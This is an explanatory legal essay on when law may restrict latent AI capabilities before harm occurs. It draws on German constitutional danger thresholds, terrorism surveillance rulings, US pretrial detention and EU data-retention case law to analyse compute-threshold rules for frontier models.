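# When law may restrict latent AI capabilities before any concrete harm materializes

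## What it means to restrict a capability before it does harm

Preventive regulation limits what people may build, own or do because of harm that has not yet happened. Examples include drug approval, licences for nuclear plants and police powers to watch a suspected plotter. In the 2020s legislators extended this approach to artificial intelligence, with laws that attach duties to an AI model because of what people could do with it. Constitutional courts have reviewed the older kinds of preventive measure for decades, and their tests are the best available guide to how far the newer laws may go.

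Suppose a developer tests a newly trained model before release, and the results suggest that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance by finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. May a law stop the release when nobody has misused the model and the police know of no one who intends to?

A latent capability is something people could do with a model, a tool or a store of data, whether or not anyone has done it yet. Such capabilities are often dual-use, meaning that the same ability can be useful or harmful. For example, both vaccine laboratories and attackers need to know how viruses spread. Legislators worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can materially help with a grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer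 network. Evaluators may ask the model specialist questions, or compare how far novices get on a task with and without its help.

A capability-threshold rule is a law that attaches duties or prohibitions to a model once it passes a set level of ability, or of some stand-in for ability. The European Union and California already have such rules. The usual stand-in is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A compute threshold is a set number of operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26, that triggers the rule. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to evaluate.

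Most of the relevant case law comes from four courts. The German Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, enforces the fundamental rights in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, and can declare statutes void. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, gives binding interpretations of EU law and can annul EU legislation that breaches the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries. The US Supreme Court is the final interpreter of the US Constitution and can hold federal and state laws unconstitutional.

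### Danger, precaution and the risk that remains

German law has a precise vocabulary for harm that has not happened yet. In *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law*, the Munich law professor Peter M. Huber treats danger as the foundation of German administrative law, since in many fields an authority must show a danger before it can act. It need not show that anyone has already been harmed. For example, Ortsamt Hemelingen, a district office in Bremen, explains that a road authority may restrict traffic before a car has killed or badly injured a child.

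But the police may not act on a mere possibility of harm. Holler's *Eine klausurpraktische Systematisierung der Gefahrbegriffe im Polizeirecht*, a guide for law students, ranks "latent danger" lowest and adds that it is not really a danger at all. The term describes a situation in which damage may arise some day if further acts or circumstances follow, which is not probable enough to give the police grounds to intervene. The developer's model looks much like this, since an attacker would have to obtain it, want to kill, find the materials and then succeed with them. If police law were the only preventive law, the release could go ahead.

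The other terms are easiest to explain with one example, the sky lantern. *Begriff des Luftfahrzeugs; Rechtfertigung des generellen Aufstiegsverbots für Fluglaternen durch Brandgefahr* (2017), a judgment of Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, describes it as a paper balloon, open at the bottom, with a candle hanging from two wires. It can climb to 500 metres and stay up for twenty minutes, and nobody can steer it after launch.

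The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) defines a concrete danger ("specific danger" in the court's English translations) as a situation in which, unless someone intervenes, the expected course of events will with sufficient probability violate a protected interest, in the individual case and within the foreseeable future. An example is a man standing in a yard on a windy night with a lit lantern in his hands and a thatched barn downwind. *Abgrenzungen der Gefahrbegriffe* (Heißenhuber, 2026), a teaching paper for the Bavarian police, gives a working check that officers should be able to say, for the most part, who, where, when and how. They don't need a name, so an unknown arsonist who sets one fire after another in Munich also poses a concrete danger.

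A few days earlier, the man had bought fifty lanterns and told friends that he would send them up over the crowded old town around New Year. Nobody knew the street or the hour, and nobody could forecast the wind. The police could not yet show how a lantern would probably set a roof on fire, so the danger was not concrete, but it may already have been an identifiable danger, the Federal Constitutional Court's lower threshold. The court's *Order of 14 November 2024* (2024), a decision on long-term police observation, sets two conditions that must generally hold. The facts must show what type of incident may occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time, and they must point to particular people, known well enough for the police to aim the measure at them. For terrorism, the court accepts less knowledge of the incident if a person's own conduct makes an attack likely. General experience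 is never enough, so the police could not act against this man merely because lanterns sometimes start fires.

A rule-maker, however, can set the man aside and consider the type of conduct, which is lighting an open flame under a paper balloon and leaving it to the wind. An abstract danger exists when a type of conduct will, on a general view, cause damage with sufficient probability. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht requires solid knowledge of the hazard common to all such cases and of how it usually unfolds, and the typical risk must considerably exceed the ordinary risks of life. For lanterns, this knowledge included a list of fires since 2008, one of them fatal. A general ban justified by an abstract danger applies to everyone, even an owner who can show that a particular flight would have been harmless.

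The word "abstract" describes what the forecast is about, not how remote the harm is. Holler notes that abstract and concrete danger differ in point of view, since the first is judged for typical cases and the second for the case at hand. Heißenhuber gives the example of an unclaimed suitcase in an airport terminal, which is quite unlikely to hold a bomb but is a concrete danger because so many lives are at stake. An abstract danger can come close to certainty. Rules for mass products rest on the fact that small risks add up over many cases. To take invented figures, if each lantern flight has one chance in ten thousand of starting a fire and people launch fifty thousand lanterns, the probability of at least one fire is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or more than 99 per cent, although almost every flight ends harmlessly.

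Sometimes officials see signs of a danger but have too little information to make a forecast. For example, a shop might report that the candle holders in one batch of lanterns may come loose. German lawyers call this a suspected danger. Huber reports that some scholars would allow no interference with anyone's rights at this stage, while the courts and most scholars allow measures to investigate the possible danger but not measures to avert it. Under the majority view, the authority may have the batch examined. On that reasoning, an order to test a model is easier to defend than an order to withhold it.

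Examination cannot always establish whether a product is dangerous. If a manufacturer treats a lantern's paper with a new flame retardant, toxicologists may be unable to say whether the smoke harms people who breathe it, or when they will know. Huber calls a decision made in such ignorance a risk decision and gives drugs, food preservatives and radiation as examples. Restricting the lantern would be precautionary because scientists cannot yet say whether harm will occur or how likely it is. But under EU case law, a restriction cannot be justified by a hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support.

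Finally, suppose the manufacturer replaces the candle with a small electric lamp with a tested battery. A battery may still catch fire. This is residual risk, which remains after reasonable precautions and which citizens must accept. In Huber's account of nuclear law, the state must reduce the probability of an accident until one seems practically impossible by all experience, and the remaining risk is residual.

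None of these definitions gives "sufficient probability" a fixed value. The required probability falls as the threatened harm grows, a rule that the Federal Constitutional Court applies to surveillance and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht to general bans. But judges do not simply multiply probability by damage. If they did, a harm a thousand times worse would need only a thousandth of the probability, and almost any guess would justify restricting a weapon that might kill millions. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that vague indications of a possible danger cannot justify surveillance that intrudes deeply on private life, however high the stakes.

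It is hard to say whether restricting the developer's model would address an abstract danger or be a precaution. Lawmakers could base the lantern rule on years of fires, but a new model has no accident record. An evaluation shows what the model can do for a willing user, but not how many such users there will be.

### How courts weigh a restriction

A danger gives the state a reason to act but does not determine how severe the restriction may be. German and European courts decide that with the proportionality test, in which judges ask whether a measure that restricts rights has a legitimate purpose and is suitable, necessary and appropriate. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) used these four criteria as headings when it reviewed pandemic restrictions.

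The first two requirements, a legitimate purpose and suitability, are usually easy to satisfy. Preventing fires is a legitimate purpose, and a ban on lanterns is suitable if it can achieve that purpose. Necessity is harder because it depends on whether a milder measure would work equally well. The lantern owner in the administrative case proposed several. Sellers could add a leaflet warning against flights in strong wind, but each owner would still decide whether to fly, perhaps during a family party. Lanterns could carry candles that burn for a shorter time, but no law prescribed how manufacturers must build them, so somebody would have to inspect them. A ban could cover only built-up areas, but wind could carry lanterns across the boundary. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht finds a restriction unnecessary only if a milder and equally effective measure clearly exists, so doubt about the alternatives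 helps the state.

Appropriateness, which the court also calls proportionality in the strict sense, means that the burden must be fair given the gain. Most people lose little by giving up a lantern flight, but a person who makes lanterns for a living loses more. The Federal Constitutional Court says that in surveillance cases the decisive limits come from this last step, and that its strictness depends on the severity of the interference and the weight of the public interest.

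Applied to the developer's model, the necessity step would raise the technical question of whether the developer could protect the public equally well by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or by giving access only to vetted users. Either might work as long as the model stays on the developer's own computers. Once anyone can download it, the developer largely loses control of both safeguards.

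American courts instead begin by classifying the law, which determines how closely they review it. Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis, a test that legislatures nearly always pass. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve that interest as well. Many laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content face intermediate scrutiny, which they often survive. Such a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but the government need not choose the least restrictive means. An American court would quickly resolve a dispute about a lantern ban, but a dispute about an AI model might begin with a long argument over whether publishing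 the model is speech.

### A person, everyone's data, or a product

The courts developed these standards for measures of very different kinds, and a standard taken from one kind can mislead in another.

The state may act against a particular person, for example by watching the man with the fifty lanterns, searching his cellar or taking the lanterns away. Because he has perhaps done nothing wrong, the state must justify the measure with facts about him. This is where the requirement of a concrete and identifiable danger typically applies. The Federal Constitutional Court ties that requirement to how deeply a measure intrudes on private life, and leaves legislators more room when it intrudes less.

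The state may also collect data on everyone. Suppose every shop had to record who buys lanterns and keep the list for a year, in case of a fire. Nearly all the buyers are harmless, and none are listed because of individual suspicion, so the rule can't be assessed by asking whether such suspicion is justified. The relevant questions include how much the list reveals, how long shops keep it, and what the police must show before they may look at it.

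A rule-maker can set general rules for a hazardous product without having a suspect or a list. For example, it can ban open flames in lanterns or require an official inspection before sale, based on evidence about paper, wire, wind and past fires. The concepts of abstract danger, precaution and residual risk apply to rules of this kind. These rules mostly restrict the owner's or manufacturer's freedom of action or trade and hardly affect privacy.

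General experience is enough to justify a rule about a product such as lanterns, but never enough to justify surveillance of a person. Applying the surveillance standard to products would prevent any law from restricting a model until the police had identified a likely attacker, while the opposite mistake would let officials watch individuals based on general experience alone.

A capability-threshold rule starts out as a product rule, because a property of the model triggers it and it applies to every developer whose model has that property. It remains a product rule if a worrying test result leads to a duty to add safeguards to all models of the same ability. But the result might also lead to an order forbidding only that company's release, which is closer to action against a particular person, or a duty to store and search everything the developer's users type, which is data collection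 on everyone.

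## How much danger courts require before the state may act against a person

German constitutional judges developed their scale of danger mostly in terrorism cases. In many of these cases, the police knew something about what a person might be able to do but very little about what they intended. A regulator with a worrying AI test result is in much the same position.

### The search for sleepers

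Computerised screening, *Rasterfahndung* in German, is a search for people whom nobody yet suspects. The police obtain records from other bodies and use a computer to pick out everyone who fits a profile. German police devised the method in the 1970s to fight terrorism. They used it again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it emerged that some of the attackers had lived in Germany. This time they were looking for sleepers, terrorists who live unremarkable lives until they strike.

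The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) concerned a search of personal data for terrorist sleepers in North Rhine-Westphalia. On 2 October 2001, a local court in Düsseldorf ordered the state's registration offices and universities, and the national register of foreigners, to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. They supplied about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched the profile of a Muslim man aged 18 to 40 who was a current or former student and came from one of a list of mainly Muslim countries. Across Germany, the states passed about 32,000 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other lists, including lists of people who held pilot's licences or needed security clearance under nuclear law. By the time the Constitutional Court ruled, the search had not uncovered any sleepers.

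A Moroccan student at the university in Duisburg filed the complaint. The state's police law allowed screening only against a present danger, which traditionally means that the harm has already begun or will almost certainly follow very soon. The lower courts still upheld the screening. According to an English abstract of the Federal Constitutional Court's decision (2006), the Regional Court required only that particularly serious harm be "not excluded", and the Higher Regional Court accepted a "distant possibility" of harm, although it knew of no specific signs of an attack in Germany. Some other German courts reviewing the same nationwide screening applied the traditional meaning and found no present danger.

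The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute but, by six votes to two, rejected the lower courts' reading of it. The court accepted that screening had a legitimate purpose and was necessary. It also held that a method can be suitable even if it sweeps in very many people and rarely produces anything useful, so the search's failure to find anyone did not decide the case. The lower courts' reading failed on appropriateness, the last step of the proportionality test. For a burden this heavy, the court required at least a concrete danger, with facts indicating, for instance, that someone was preparing an attack. Neither the general threat of terrorism since September 2001 nor tensions in foreign policy were enough.

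The main reason was that nothing tied the men to an attack. A sleeper by definition behaves like everyone else, so the police can search only by general traits such as age, faith and education. Even if ten of the 11,004 men the computer picked out had been sleepers, each man would have had less than one chance in a thousand of being one. The lists of pilots and nuclear workers could show which men might be able to do great damage, but not what anyone planned. The court saw no specific indication, even a remote one, that the people in the national database were sleepers or knew any.

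A search based on a general threat also has practically no limits. The statute let the police demand whatever further data they needed in the individual case. When someone seems to be preparing a particular attack, a judge can work out which data might help to stop it, but almost any data might help against terrorism in general.

### A trigger below concrete danger

The Federal Constitutional Court did not require a present danger, in which an attack is almost certain to happen very soon, because screening takes time and its results would usually come too late by then. The court also accepted that a concrete danger can be permanent, where harm might occur at any moment over a long period. It gave sleepers as an example, provided that compelling and specific facts support the forecast.

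Two years later, in a case about spyware, the court allowed the state to act even earlier. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008) dealt with a law that let North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence agency secretly break into computers and monitor their use. The agency needed only factual indications that the method would yield information about anti-constitutional activities. The court declared the power void. It held that a concrete danger also requires that the cause can be traced to individual people. But it added that a secret search may be justified if specific facts indicate an impending danger to an exceptionally important interest, even if no one can yet show with sufficient probability that the danger will materialise in the near future.

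The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) extended this lower trigger to secret surveillance more generally and called it a *hinreichend konkretisierte Gefahr*, or identifiable danger. The case concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office's counter-terrorism powers, which ranged from bugging homes to using undercover investigators. The test has the same two parts as in the example of the man with the fifty lanterns, and the authorities need specific facts for both. They must be able to tell what kind of incident to expect within a foreseeable period, and they must know enough about who is involved to aim the measure at those people and largely confine it to them. They need not yet know how events will lead to the damage.

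The interest at stake must also be weighty, such as life, bodily safety, personal liberty or the security of the state. In the 2008 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court added the functioning of vital public infrastructure to this list.

For terrorism, the Federal Constitutional Court relaxed the first part of its test because attackers often plan far ahead, act alone and have no criminal record. A person's own conduct can then be enough, and the court gives the example of someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp abroad. Training camps, like flying lessons, teach skills that a terrorist could use, but choosing to attend a camp is also good evidence of a person's purpose. Developers also train powerful AI models deliberately, but doing so has obvious lawful purposes and doesn't make any particular attack likely.

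The police may secretly search a computer at a lower level of danger than they need to compare student records, even though the search reveals far more about a person. This is because the second part of the test requires facts that already point to the person whose computer the police want to search. Screening has no such link to particular people, and in 2006 the court required a concrete danger partly to make up for that.

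### How far the required probability can fall

Under the 2006 order, legislators may accept a lower probability of harm, and less certainty about the facts behind it, as the threatened harm grows and as the interference with rights becomes lighter. The judges also consider how likely the measure is to succeed. The lower courts had erred by considering only the size of the possible harm.

The rule also sets a minimum probability. Even for exceptionally weighty interests, the court holds that "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with", and any serious interference must also rest on specific facts. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the same limit to secret surveillance, ruling out triggers so early that not even the basic characteristics of a danger are foreseeable. A test based only on expected harm would instead allow a measure whenever p × H is greater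 than B, where p is the probability of the harm, H its size and B the burden on the people affected. The required probability would then be B/H, which shrinks towards zero as H grows.

The judges have never set a numerical minimum for the probability of harm, which left lower courts room to reach conflicting decisions after September 2001. Justice Haas, who dissented in 2006, agreed with the majority that the required probability may fall as the potential harm grows. She disagreed largely about the burden the search imposed. She considered the burden on each man minor because the authorities already held the data, the computer compared them in seconds, and searching millions of others took nothing more from him. The majority thought the number of people searched made the intrusion worse, because nearly all of them had given the state no reason to look at them. Someone who shares Haas's view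 of the burden can therefore apply the majority's own rule and uphold the search.

### Crimes of preparation, contacts and stored data

Legislators can try to avoid the danger test by criminalising steps that come before the harm. German law punishes people for preparing certain acts of political violence and for forming a terrorist organisation, even if no one is harmed. If the prospect of such a crime were enough for the police to use surveillance data, they would be acting to prevent the preparation of a harm rather than the harm itself.

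In *§§ 20, 21 BVerfSchG partiell verfassungswidrig* (28 September 2022), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on when the domestic intelligence agencies may pass secretly gathered data to the police and prosecutors. The complainant had helped the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group, and been convicted of aiding nine murders. He challenged a statute that required the agencies to pass on information when facts indicated that this was necessary to prevent or prosecute offences against state security. The court held that legislators may let crimes of preparation or mere endangerment trigger such transfers, but only if the statute also requires, in each case, a concrete or identifiable danger to the interest that the crime protects, such as human life.

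The judges said that an impending crime will often, but not always, amount to such a danger. For example, the police might know that someone is about to commit the crime of collecting money for a terrorist organisation, but have no sign that an attack is taking shape.

The order leaves crimes of preparation in place and concerns only how the authorities may use secretly gathered data to stop them. By the same reasoning, a parliament could make it a crime to release an AI model above a certain threshold, but the prospect of an unlawful release would not by itself justify breaking into the developer's computers. The authorities would still need facts indicating a danger to life or a comparable interest.

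The danger test applied when the agencies passed data on, not when they collected it, because these agencies cannot arrest or search anyone. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 26 April 2022* (2022), on Bavaria's intelligence law, accepts that an agency without such powers may have different thresholds for surveillance if strict conditions govern what it shares. In the September order, the court explains that such an agency may take mildly intrusive measures merely because a group needs watching, before there is any sign of a danger that would allow the police to act. Separating the agency from the police would protect nobody if it could then freely hand its findings to officers who can make arrests.

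Two decisions in the autumn of 2024 applied the scale to more routine police work. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) examined the Federal Criminal Police Office's power to watch a suspect's contacts, for instance with undercover officers. To watch the suspect, the Office needed facts about the type of offence and its timing, or conduct that made an offence specifically probable. To watch a contact, it needed only facts suggesting that the suspect intended an offence and that the contact had a certain connection to it. The statute therefore made it easier to watch the contact than the suspect. The judges held that the Office may watch a contact only if comparable surveillance of the person responsible for the danger would also be permissible.

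The same judgment covered the identity data of people facing criminal charges, which the police keep for possible use in later investigations. The Federal Constitutional Court requires less than an identifiable danger for this, but it still requires a forecast about the person. Facts must show a sufficient likelihood that the person will be connected to possible crimes and that these particular data can help to prevent or solve them. The law must also limit how long the police may keep the data, because a forecast becomes less persuasive over time unless something new happens.

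In its order of 14 November 2024, the court applied the two-part test even to long-term observation, which may only involve following a person through the streets, without entering a home or accessing a computer.

### Detention before trial in the United States

The best-known American ruling on preventing future crime concerned a much heavier measure, imprisonment before trial. In 1986 federal prosecutors in New York charged Anthony Salerno, the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family, with racketeering. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed a judge to detain people accused of certain serious crimes if no conditions of release could reasonably assure the safety of others. The prosecutors offered wiretap evidence and said two witnesses would testify that Salerno had taken part in murder conspiracies, and the judge ordered detention. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court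 upheld the Act by six votes to three.

The majority reasoned that Congress meant the detention to prevent harm, not to punish, and that the procedure was strict enough. The government had to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The accused could have a lawyer, testify, cross-examine witnesses and appeal at once, and the judge had to give written reasons. If the government proved to that standard that the accused posed an "identified and articulable threat" to an individual or the community, a court could detain them.

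Both courts demand evidence about the individual. The German scale concerns how probable, near and definite the harm must be, while the American standard concerns how firmly the government must prove its case. Because the American standard leaves open how probable a future crime has to be, a judge could find clear and convincing evidence of a threat that will probably never materialise.

The Act also applied only to people already facing charges, whereas the German police may act against someone who has committed no crime. Justice Marshall attacked this feature in his dissent. He argued that the government could no longer hold someone under the Act after a jury acquitted them, however strong its evidence of future danger, so the power to detain rested on an unproven accusation. The majority gave only a limited answer, because Salerno had challenged the Act as a whole, and the Act would survive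 that challenge if it could operate lawfully in some cases.

### The objection from rare catastrophes

Critics can object that such a scale works for burglaries but fails for catastrophes. When an event is very rare, the police have few earlier cases to learn from. The people who plan it hide their preparations, and the damage may be irreversible. The police may learn the first specific fact about a particular person only days before thousands die, or afterwards. Haas made a version of this argument in 2006, reasoning that the fear of death is itself a loss of freedom, so a state that protects people from attack makes them freer, including the men whose records it searches.

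The majority of the Federal Constitutional Court replied that the constitution does not let the state pursue absolute security, which it could hardly achieve, and then only by abolishing freedom. The state has a duty to protect life but may fulfil it only by constitutional means. If a sufficiently terrible threat could override the final weighing of a measure's burden against its gain, citizens would be protected only from useless or unnecessary measures, and almost no security measure fails on those grounds.

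The judges have also partly met the objection in practice. In 2006 they stopped requiring a present danger for screening, in 2008 they allowed secret searches on the basis of an identifiable danger, and by 2016 they no longer required the police to know what kind of terrorist attack to expect. At each step they still required facts about a person or a particular situation.

This only partly answers the objection. The court in effect accepts that some attackers will go unnoticed, and it does not argue that the resulting losses will be small. The sleeper search is weak evidence for either side. It shows that a low threshold can subject thousands of people to a search without finding an attacker, but there may have been no sleepers to find. The court's position is strongest where a mistaken forecast leads the state to act against a person who has done nothing. It is weaker where the state restricts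 an object, and courts accept more uncertainty when they review rules for hazardous technologies.

### What makes the test strict

Secrecy is one of the main reasons for the strict scale. The Federal Constitutional Court's 2008 judgment treats secret state action as an exception that needs special justification. People who don't know about a measure in advance cannot go to court to stop it, or even influence the investigation by co-operating or explaining, so a judge or an equally independent body must normally approve a serious secret measure beforehand. The student from Duisburg could sue only because the order for the sleeper search had become public.

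The test also becomes stricter as a measure reaches further into private life. A personal computer may hold letters, photographs and diaries, and a long intrusion also captures passwords and everything the user does online. The judges therefore set the same threshold for every authority that wants to access one secretly, including intelligence agencies, which are otherwise subject to looser rules. Bugging a home is one of the deepest intrusions and requires an acute danger, meaning that both the threatened damage and its probability must be high.

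Finally, it matters whether the state singles people out, and whether they gave it a reason to. In the 2006 order, the judges weighed the risk that a man who matched the profile would be investigated further, and that neighbours or employers would regard men like him as potential terrorists. They treated the burden on a person as heavier the less he had done to prompt it.

A public law that requires every developer to test models above a certain threshold raises few of these concerns. The developer knows about the duty and can challenge it in court, the test examines a product rather than anyone's private life, and the duty implies no suspicion. All three concerns would apply if the authorities secretly searched what users had typed into the model to find the few who might be planning an attack.

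## Data retention: storing everyone's data in case it is needed

Police who have facts about a suspect can watch what that person does next, but they can find out what the person did last month only if somebody kept a record. Telephone and internet companies have little reason to keep records once a customer has paid the bill. Data retention laws require these companies to keep records on all their customers for a set period, whether or not they are under suspicion, so that investigators can ask for some of the records later.

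Traffic data show who contacted whom, when and for how long, and location data show where a mobile phone was. The records don't include what people say or write, but a store of them for a whole country is still a powerful latent capability. Someone who could search it freely might work out who belongs to a protest group, who really runs it and which member repeatedly calls a psychiatrist.

In 2006 the EU made data retention compulsory through a directive, a type of EU law that member states must implement through their own legislation. Companies had to keep the records for between six months and two years. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the German version in 2010, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down the directive in 2014. But the two courts disagreed about whether a state may create such a store at all.

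### Storage under strict rules

Germany had chosen a six-month retention period. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court treated the storage as an interference by the state, even though private companies kept the data, because the companies had no choice and did it only for the authorities' purposes. The judges considered the interference particularly serious because it covered virtually every citizen's calls and emails without anyone having to show even an abstract danger first. It also exposed innocent people to the risk of having to explain themselves to the police because their phone had been near a crime scene or they had taken a call from someone under investigation.

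All eight judges nonetheless agreed that storage of this kind can be constitutional. German law strictly forbids the state to stockpile personal data for purposes it has yet to define, but a retention law can define its purposes. The data also stayed with many separate companies, so no official could browse them, and the companies had to delete them when the storage period ended. The court considered a period of six months only just acceptable.

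The outcome therefore depended on the rules governing the stored data. The judges began with security, because companies under cost pressure have little incentive to protect data that they keep only for the state. The statute itself must set a particularly high security standard that keeps up with technical knowledge, and companies may not weigh that standard freely against their costs. An independent data protection officer must help supervise the companies, and breaches must carry adequate penalties.

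Investigators may obtain the data only if specific facts point to a serious offence, and the legislature must decide in advance which offences count. The police and the intelligence agencies may obtain the data to prevent harm only if facts show at least an identifiable danger to life, liberty or a similarly important interest. They must examine the data promptly, delete what they do not need and label the rest, so that any authority that later receives the data knows how the state obtained them. They may not obtain data on some calls, such as those to anonymous crisis lines.

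The judges also wanted people to know when the state uses their data. Criminal investigators should normally tell them beforehand, and may act secretly only if the case requires it and a judge agrees. Anyone who finds out afterwards must be able to go to court. A judge must generally approve each request in advance, and the company then extracts the records itself, so the police never have direct access to the store.

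The court was more lenient about IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Police who already have an address can ask a company which customer was using it without a judge's approval or a suspicion of serious crime, but they need some initial suspicion or a concrete danger.

The German statute required a judge's warrant for criminal investigations but failed most of the other conditions. It required companies to take little more than ordinary care with the data. It allowed access for virtually any offence committed by phone or computer, and it let the police and intelligence agencies use the data for almost all their tasks. Seven of the eight judges found the storage provisions unconstitutional. The court split four to four on whether the provisions could stay in force until parliament repaired them, so under the usual rule they were void immediately.

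The judgment also limits how many such stores a state may create. The court said that once this one exists, legislators have considerably less room to create others, and that a law that tried to preserve everything of possible use to the police would be unconstitutional however strictly it controlled access. A new store that looks harmless on its own may therefore be unconstitutional because of the stores that already exist.

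### The two dissents

Justices Schluckebier and Eichberger agreed that the law protected the data too poorly, but thought the majority had exaggerated the burden of storage. Schluckebier pointed out that the records stayed with the company the customer had chosen and did not include the content of any conversation. He saw no objective reason for people to feel watched if the data were secure. He also stressed the state's duty to protect victims of crime. As flat-rate contracts spread, companies had stopped keeping records that investigators used to rely on, and he thought parliament could respond without detailed instructions from judges.

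Eichberger added that nobody had shown empirically that retention changes how people communicate. He accused the majority of always assuming the worst use of the stored data, with the authorities reconstructing a person's movements and social life. He argued that many requests would concern a single incident, a short period and a few people. He also found the majority inconsistent, because it did not object when the police obtained similar records that companies had kept for technical reasons.

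A similar dispute arises over whether regulators should judge AI models by the most dangerous thing they enable or by what nearly all users do with them. The majority's approach makes sense for safeguards, which exist to prevent the worst use and must be in place before anyone attempts it. Eichberger's argument is stronger for individual requests. The fact that a database could reveal a year of someone's life does not make a request for one evening's calls more intrusive.

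### Why the Court of Justice rejected general storage

The campaign group Digital Rights challenged the directive in Ireland, suing as the owner of a mobile phone. A regional government and more than 11,000 people challenged it in Austria. None of them had to prove that anyone had looked at their records.

The CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) accepts that retention serves a legitimate aim and can help investigators, even though criminals can avoid it by communicating anonymously. It also accepts that retention leaves the core of the right to privacy intact, because companies do not store the content of communications. The court struck down the Data Retention Directive because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. The directive covered practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime, and lawyers, doctors and others with a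 duty of secrecy. It set no conditions for access, gave no objective basis for choosing a retention period between six months and two years, and let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data.

Because the directive had so many faults, governments could still hope that better rules on access and security would make general retention lawful, as they could in Germany. The day after the judgment, the Swedish operator Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop storing data, and the resulting dispute brought the question back to the CJEU. The CJEU (2016) then ruled out the general storage of traffic and location data for fighting crime, however serious. It allowed targeted retention when objective evidence linked a group of people to serious crime or showed that an area had a high risk of it. Access to the data normally required a suspicion of serious crime and prior approval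 by a court or an independent body.

Germany tried again in 2015 with a law that reduced the retention periods to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data. In *SpaceNet* (2022), a case brought by two German providers, the CJEU held that this was still general retention and that even a few weeks of data can reveal a great deal about a person. It also rejected the central idea of the 2010 German judgment, reasoning that storage and access are separate interferences that each need their own justification, so strict rules on access cannot make unlawful storage lawful.

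The German judges had asked whether the state could be trusted to use the data properly. The CJEU first requires a reason for storing a particular person's data, and a government fighting crime has no such reason for most people. Because EU law takes precedence over national law, this stricter view now governs German legislation too.

### Exceptions for particular aims and data

French and Belgian courts asked the CJEU to rule on data retention for national security, which it had not yet done. *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020) weighs the seriousness of each kind of storage against the importance of its aim. The table shows the resulting scheme, including the effect of *SpaceNet* and of a 2024 ruling on online copyright. A court or an independent body must also generally approve access to traffic and location data in advance.

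| Aim | Data | Threat or link required | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Traffic and location data of all users | Serious threat to the country that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Strictly necessary period, renewable while the threat lasts | Court or independent body with binding powers can check the order |
| Serious crime or public security | Traffic and location data of all users | Not allowed, whatever the threat | Even a few weeks is too long | Cannot make the storage lawful |
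| Serious crime, public security or national security | Traffic and location data of selected groups or places | Objective evidence of a link to serious crime or a security risk | Strictly necessary period, renewable | Clear legal safeguards |
| Serious crime, public security or national security | IP addresses from which all users connect | No link to the individual user | Strictly necessary period | Strict conditions on use |
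| Any crime (since 2024) | The same IP addresses, kept strictly apart from other data | No link for storage; suspected offence for access | Strictly necessary period | Prior approval for some uses; regular independent audit |
| Any crime | Names and contact details of all users | None | No specific limit | Clear legal safeguards |
| Serious crime or national security | Records that companies already hold, frozen for an investigation | Serious offence or attack that has happened or that officials reasonably suspect | Fixed period, renewable | Court can review the order |

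An authority may not use the most permissive rule to have data retained and then search that data for a less important purpose. For example, if companies kept the data because of a threat to national security, the police may not use it to prosecute an ordinary theft.

The condition in the first row, a "genuine and present or foreseeable" threat to national security, concerns the whole country. Such threats include activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a state's basic structures or directly threaten its population. The government needs sufficiently solid grounds for believing that the threat exists or is foreseeable, but it need not name anyone who poses it. Stored data must ordinarily be connected to the purpose of storing it, but here the threat itself is enough to establish that connection for every user in the country.

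This test is much looser than the German one for watching a person. It is also looser than the test for the search for sleepers, which the general threat after September 2001 did not meet. The 2020 judgment even permits a similar search while such a threat lasts. France wanted companies to analyze all their users' data by computer for signs of terrorism. The CJEU allowed this for a strictly limited period, subject to binding review, but required search criteria reliable enough to pick out people whom the police could reasonably suspect. The criteria also may not treat religion or ethnic origin as a sign of terrorism regardless of what a person has done. The profile that the German police used in 2001 would probably fail, because it relied on faith and country of origin and included no suspicious conduct.

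Governments tried to fit more than national security threats into the first row. In Ireland, a man convicted of murder, partly on the basis of telephone records, challenged the law on such records. The CJEU (2022) held that even crime that serious is not a threat to national security. To show such a threat, a state needs sufficiently concrete circumstances, beyond the permanent risk that someone will commit a serious offence.

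A threat that is both concrete and permanent is harder to deal with. Under the 2020 judgment, retention must not become systematic, but the government may renew an order for as long as the threat persists, and terrorism may persist for decades. In 2021 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted that the existing threat justified general retention, provided that the government reassessed it regularly. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, argues that this position distorts the CJEU's approach. Regular reassessment does little to keep retention exceptional if it finds the same threat every year.

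### Separating the data

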